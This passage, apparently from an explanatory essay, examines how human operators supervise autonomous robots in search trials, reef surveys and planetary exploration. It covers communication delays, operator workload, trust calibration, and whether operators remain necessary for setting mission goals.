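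Software on the robot can prevent some of these losses if scientists know in advance what deserves a longer look. Xu and colleagues describe how PIXL, an instrument on the Perseverance rover, takes longer measurements at points whose composition meets preset rules. For anything the rules don't cover, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the time available for a decision with the time it takes to get outside help.

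### Limits that more bandwidth would not remove

The operators in the Brisbane missions had good communications because the team had placed radio relays around the courses beforehand. Detections still had to wait until an operator looked at them. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection when they were directing the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the image until ten minutes later and submitted it almost 14 minutes into the mission.

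On the reef, the modem takes longer to send one photograph than these operators took on average to look at a detection. A faster link would reverse this. If a biologist needs ten seconds to judge a 20-kilobyte photograph, they can keep up with at most 16,000 bits per second, which is only slightly more than the fastest modem in the earlier comparison provides. On a faster link, pictures would pile up on the ship unless software chose among them.

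Workload is another problem. Both operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they were in control, but did not rate their performance significantly better. One said that with a joystick in hand, "you can't do anything else", and had to choose between robots that needed steering at the same time. *Autonomous mission planning for planetary surface exploration* cites earlier work that advised against having one person fully manage more than one robot, and gives the operator the smaller job of marking where interesting things are likely to be.

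Operators can also trust a robot too little or too much. In the shelf experiment, letting the robot attempt a hard object was worth 1.25 points on average and taking over was worth nothing, so distrustful participants gave up points on average by stepping in. If the penalty for failure had been more than 9 points, the attempt would have lost points on average, and trusting participants would have been wrong to allow it.

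People's trust also didn't follow the robot's reliability very closely. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that a failure with an easy object turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a hard one. Success with an easy object did nothing to restore lost trust. A reef robot that mistakes plain sand for coral might therefore lose more of its operator's trust than one that overlooks a rare sponge, although overlooking the sponge could matter more.

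Long periods without involvement are harder to study. Robinson and colleagues suggest that good autonomy may have reduced the operators' awareness of the situation, but they saw no sign of disengagement in 30-minute missions. One operator did submit some detections late after getting distracted by watching the robots.

The shelf experiment hints at what happens with less committed people. Its researchers discarded the data of six of the first 39 participants and two of the next 20, for behaviour such as inattention, checking their phones or failing to follow basic instructions. The published scores therefore describe people who mostly paid attention. The first experiment also lasted only about an hour. A biologist who receives one photograph every five minutes for eight hours has many more chances to lose track, and neither study measured how well an operator decides after a wait like that.

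### Is the operator becoming optional?

Robinson and colleagues see a possible shift from "operator as necessary" to "operator as optional". Half of their pairs of missions ended in a tie, and one operator said that the robots seemed to have covered the last course faster on their own. *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* reports a similar result from geology field tests, where a rover that was given scientists' hypotheses and could analyse its own measurements worked more efficiently and collected data faster than one under standard human direction.

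This view is probably right about execution on familiar terrain. The robots' main failure in Brisbane was at a narrow gap, a kind of problem engineers can work on. Where robots still get stuck, an operator who is available for two minutes may be nearly as useful as one who watches throughout.

However, these trials can't show that operators are unnecessary for setting goals, because people had already set the goals. DARPA had chosen which objects mattered and made each worth one point. An operator who noticed a dangerous crack in a tunnel roof and sent a robot to examine it would have lost time and earned no points. The geology rover likewise tested hypotheses that people had given it.

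A fixed score can make useful help look harmful. Suppose a biologist interrupts an eight-hour fish count for one hour to trace the dead coral. If fish were equally easy to find all day, this would lower a score based on the fish count by 12.5%. The simulated gains from queries can't measure the value of changing a goal either, because the simulated operator's interests never changed.

This objection doesn't prove that operators choose better goals during a mission than before it. They might pursue a distraction, or spoil a count that another team needed for comparison. The geoscientists at White Sands changed their priorities, but nobody collected a second set of data under the original priorities.

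A fairer test would send two similar robots to the same reef, one with a fixed goal and one with a goal its operator could revise. Biologists who didn't know which robot took which pictures would then say which set they preferred, so they wouldn't need to write a new score. The operator couldn't be one of the judges, because operators would tend to favour their own choices.
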